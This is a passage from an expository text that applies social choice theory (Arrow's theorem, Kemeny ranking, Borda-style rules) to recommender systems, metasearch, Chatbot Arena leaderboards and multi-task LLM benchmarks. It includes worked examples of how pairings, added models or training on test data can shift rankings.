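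*Collaborative filtering* predicts what one person will like from other people's ratings. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, set out four conditions for such a system. Applied to films, they concern the predicted order of the ones a user has not yet seen:

- *Universal domain*: the system accepts any set of ratings, and makes a prediction for every film that somebody has rated.
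- *Unanimity*: if everyone else rates one unseen film above another, so does the prediction.
- *Independence*: if the ratings of the films the user has seen stay fixed, the predicted order of two unseen films depends only on the ratings of those two.
- *Scale invariance*: the predicted order stays the same if someone's ratings are all multiplied by a positive number or all shifted by the same amount.

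They conclude that, with at least three unseen films, the only methods that meet all four conditions pick one other user and copy that user's preferences. The ratings of films the user has already seen can determine whom to copy.

The person whose preferences the system copies is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but a fairly harmless one. Each user can have a different dictator, presumably someone with similar taste, and nobody else has to watch the recommended films. Non-dictatorship therefore matters much less here than in an election. The main drawback is that the system ignores what all the other users know.

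The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the system may use the films a user has seen to judge whose taste is similar, but not to interpret anyone's marks. Without this assumption, a system could calculate each person's average mark and typical spread on those films, express their other marks relative to these, and average the results. This would meet all four conditions without copying anyone, although people who gave all those films the same mark would need separate treatment. The method assumes that a typical gap in one person's marks means as much as a typical gap in another's, which is the kind of comparison Arrow rejected.

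Early systems such as GroupLens and Ringo took a weighted average of other users' ratings, giving more weight to users whose past ratings were similar. This breaks scale invariance. Suppose Ben and Cal have equal weight. Ben rates film X 9 and film Y 6, while Cal rates them 5 and 7, so X has the higher average, 7 to 6.5. If Cal used a wider range and expressed the same opinions as 4 and 8, Y would lead by 7 to 6.5. Pennock and colleagues show that weighted averages are the only methods left if scale invariance is weakened to treat differences between ratings as comparable across users.

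GroupLens could also violate unanimity, because it gave negative weight to people whose ratings tended to be the opposite of the user's. If a user had disliked everything the others enjoyed, it would favour whichever of two films the others all liked less. That may well be a good recommendation, so unanimity is not obviously a reasonable condition here either.

*Trust-based recommendation systems* (2008) adds another impossibility result. It proposes five axioms for systems that use people's trust in one another and proves that no system can satisfy all five. In practice, large services moved to models that represent each user and each item by a list of learned numbers, and later to neural networks trained on clicks and viewing. These models generally violate independence, because ratings of one film can change the numbers learned for others. Few developers would object, since those ratings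 are useful evidence about taste.

### Merging search results

In 2001 the web had at least 24 general-purpose search engines, and *metasearch* engines merged their results. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) treated merging as an election with a few voters (the search engines) and a great many candidates (the pages). Non-dictatorship is essential here because merging is meant to avoid relying on one engine. Unrestricted domain is also reasonable because spammers try to produce rankings that nobody expected.

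Dwork and colleagues favoured Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, but found it too slow. Ten pages can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and 20 pages in more than 2 × 10¹⁸. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, they directly give the Kemeny ranking. When there are many overlapping cycles, applying the rule means finding the set of majority preferences that can be overturned with the fewest added disagreements, and overturning one affects which others must be overturned. Dwork and colleagues proved that finding the Kemeny ranking is *NP-hard* even with only four lists, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of pages.

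They proposed several substitutes:

- *Footrule ranking* minimises the total difference between each page's position in the merged list and its positions in the original lists. A computer can do this quickly if every engine ranks every page, and the result has at most twice as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking.
- *Markov chain ranking* imagines a surfer who repeatedly picks another page at random. In one version, the surfer moves to it if most of the engines that list both pages rank it higher. Pages where the surfer spends more time come higher in the merged list.
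- *Local Kemenization* starts with any merged list and moves a page up past its neighbour whenever most of the engines that list both rank it higher.

The last method works well against spam. Suppose a spammer fools one of three engines into ranking the pages S, A, B, C, where S is the spam. The other two rank them A, B, C, S. The Borda count gives S 3 points and C only 2, so the spam comes third. But two engines rank C above S, so local Kemenization swaps them and S ends up last. This protection disappears if the spammer fools most of the engines.

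All these methods can violate independence, so a new page can still change the order of two others. Later researchers concentrated on getting closer to the Kemeny ranking. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024) minimised essentially the Soft Kemeny loss described earlier. On 865 sets of rankings from a public archive, their rankings differed from the exact Kemeny ranking on at most 4.3% of pairs on average.

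Metasearch engines are now a niche product, but search systems still routinely merge ranked lists, for example to combine a keyword search with a search by meaning. A common method, *reciprocal rank fusion*, dates from 2009 and gives a document 1/(60 + its position) points for each list, then adds up the points. Like the Borda count, it scores documents by their positions and so violates independence.

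### Leaderboards where people vote

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a public ranking of models. Such leaderboards use Bradley–Terry scores or the closely related Elo ratings from chess, where a lead of 400 points means predicted odds of 10 to 1. Like a reward model's scores, these depend on which options are entered and how often they meet, as an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* can show:

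| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 2 | C, A, B |
| 1 | B, C, A |

C beats both A and B by 3 to 2, so C is the Condorcet winner. If the site entered only A and C, C would lead. With B entered and every pair compared equally often, A and C tie, because A's larger margin over B, 4 to 1, offsets its loss to C. If A and C are each compared with B more often than with each other, A leads. A also leads if the site enters a second copy of B. The raters' preferences are the same in every case, so the operator can decide the winner by choosing the pairings.

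Copies also distort predictions when the order is clear. In another of the paper's examples, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one B, the best-fitting ratings predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%.

If votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, uneven pairing would make some scores less precise without favouring any model. Arena votes do not, and the pairing has been very uneven. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million Arena votes and 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for a provider such as the Allen Institute for AI. The operators had also withdrawn 205 of the 243 models without announcing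 it, although their official list of retired models had only 47. Withdrawals change which models the remaining ones are compared with.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its model appeared too rarely. Their figures show that the conditions for a distorted ranking existed, but not how many places any model gained from the pairing alone.

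Their most serious finding is that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error of about 10 points in their scores, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points better than it was. This problem has little to do with Arrow's theorem, since it comes from unpublished results, which no aggregation rule can correct for.

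Independence is a more attractive condition for a leaderboard than for most elections, because companies can enter as many of their own models as the operator allows. A rule that ignores copies would remove one way to exploit that freedom. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, want ratings to ignore copies of prompts as well. In their simulation, developers who pursued higher Elo ratings produced models that specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most. They therefore rate models by an equilibrium of a game in which one player picks the prompt and two others pick models, so that duplicates have no effect.

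*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* takes the opposite view of duplicated tasks, since repeating a task is a simple way to give it more weight. Both views are reasonable, because a prompt that appears 1,000 times may show what people want from a chatbot, or a developer may have submitted it repeatedly.

### Benchmark tasks in place of raters

Many leaderboards use no human votes. They run every model on a set of tasks and rank the models by score on each task. HELM, a suite of language-model tests, orders models by *mean win rate*, the average share of other models that a model beats. Without ties, this gives the same order as average rank, which is equivalent to the Borda count.

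The table below shows how adding a weak model, Z, can reverse the two leaders:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average score | Average rank without Z | Average rank with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 85 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 73.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Y | 80 | 75 | 70 | 66 | 58 | 69.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Z | 30 | 35 | 25 | 62 | 54 | 41.2 | – | 2.6 |

Z ranks between Y and X on the last two tasks, which moves X to third place on those tasks and puts Y in the lead overall. The average scores of X and Y do not change. But averaging has its own weakness, since it counts a point on one task as equal to a point on any other. If the scores on tasks 4 and 5 were multiplied by five, Y would have the highest average.

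Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restated Arrow's theorem for benchmarks and then measured how unstable real ones are. They defined *diversity* as the amount of disagreement between tasks about the order of the models. To measure *sensitivity*, they made changes that should not matter and recorded how far the final ranking moved:

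- For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top 20% of models, then searched for the additions from the other 80% that would disturb this ranking most.
- For seven benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on a task but narrows the gaps between them, so the task counts for less in the average.

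More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. When sensitivity was measured as the share of pairs of models that changed order, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for benchmarks that use average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. On more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, the search found additions that moved a leading model by at least half the length of the list.

These are close to worst cases, since the researchers looked for the most damaging changes. Some tradeoff between varied tasks and a stable ranking is also unavoidable. If every task ranks the models identically, adding a model cannot reverse the order of two others, but then there is little reason to use more than one task. In practice tasks do disagree, and Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU, the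 multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier.

Reversals also occur when a ranking combines different measurements of the same task instead of different raters' judgments. With such measurements, *Beyond Arrow* found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects. In world history, for example, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it.

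### Choosing a rule for a leaderboard

In the table above, X beats Y on three of the five tasks, so pairwise majority would keep X ahead of Y whichever other models joined. But pairwise majority may produce a cycle, so *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* recommends maximal lotteries. The organiser finds the maximal lottery, puts every model with a positive probability in the top tier, removes those models, and repeats with the rest. Models in a cycle can then share a tier.

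Designers can also leave some pairs unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that benchmark designers usually aim for a single complete order despite Arrow's theorem. A partial order does not force a comparison of every pair, but Gibbard's result on oligarchies limits how many pairs it can rank. A rule that treats 57 tasks alike and gives each a veto might rank very few pairs.

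Independence also has a cost if developers cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compare training on a benchmark's test data to bribing voters. They calculated how many tasks a developer would need to train on to put a given model first, assuming that this brings the model to the top of those tasks and leaves its other scores unchanged. For BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was:

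| Rule | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 |
| Average score | 13 |
| Median score | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 |

Under pairwise majority, a model can tie with any rival by winning half the tasks. Mean win rate also counts its results on the other tasks, where thousands of models may beat it. Mean win rate is therefore the hardest rule to rig by training on test data, although it is also the most exposed to added models. An organiser who controls entry strictly but cannot inspect training data has a good reason to prefer it, even though it violates independence.

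### Benchmarks do not change their minds

In the 1980s the philosopher Susan Hurley questioned whether unrestricted domain makes sense when criteria take the place of people. A person who prefers A to B might have preferred B, but a fixed test with fixed scoring gives the same two models the same results every time, apart from random variation. On this view only one profile is possible, so there is no second profile to compare it with, as the independence condition requires.

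The economist Ian Little raised a similar objection to Arrow in 1952. He wrote that if tastes change, "we have, so to speak, a new world and a new order" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He saw no reason why the new collective ranking should resemble the old one.

Hurley's argument works for a finished comparison of a fixed set of models. It is weaker for a leaderboard that stays open, because each new model brings new rankings, even if the tasks stay the same. The organiser therefore has to choose a rule before seeing all the rankings, as the people in Arrow's setting do.

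Another reply is that the impossibility can arise within a single profile. In the 1970s several economists, including Robert Parks, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved *single-profile* versions of Arrow's theorem. They replaced independence with a condition that compares different pairs of options in the same profile. Under this condition, if every task orders A and B the same way as it orders C and D, the collective ranking must do so too.

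Average rank violates this condition in the table with X, Y and Z. X beats both Y and Z on tasks 1 to 3 and loses to both on tasks 4 and 5, yet average rank puts X below Y and above Z.

The proof follows the earlier one for Arrow's theorem. If a group of tasks prevails over all the others on one pair of models, the new condition makes it prevail on every pair that divides the tasks the same way. The step that splits a decisive group needs three models that the tasks rank in Condorcet's pattern. Arrow's proof can use a hypothetical profile with this pattern, but the single-profile proof requires three such models to be on the leaderboard already.

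For this reason the single-profile theorems assume a very varied set of options. With three tasks, three models can be ranked in 216 patterns. A leaderboard of 22 models might include them all, since it has 9,240 ways to choose a first, second and third model. With 57 tasks there are about 2 × 10⁴⁴ patterns, so a real leaderboard could contain at most a tiny fraction of them. The replacement condition is also open to question, because X beats Z by at least 50 points on each of the first three tasks but beats Y by only 10, and it is not clear why a rule should have to treat the two cases alike.

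The strongest evidence against assuming unrestricted domain is that real measurements follow patterns. *Beyond Arrow* tested many combinations of models and measurements on MMLU, mostly with three to five models at a time. Pairwise majority was transitive in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. It was always transitive with three measures of accuracy, but only 80.8% of the time with one measure of accuracy plus running time and output length. On OpenML, a collection of datasets for other kinds of machine learning, pairwise majority gave a complete ranking for only 40 of 80 datasets, though one model beat all the others in another 21.

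An organiser can therefore check whether pairwise majority gives a ranking, and publish it if it does. A new model could create a cycle, so the organiser also needs a plan for that case. *Beyond Arrow* recommends first checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, the organiser can publish a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, and choose among them by whatever matters most for the application, such as accuracy.
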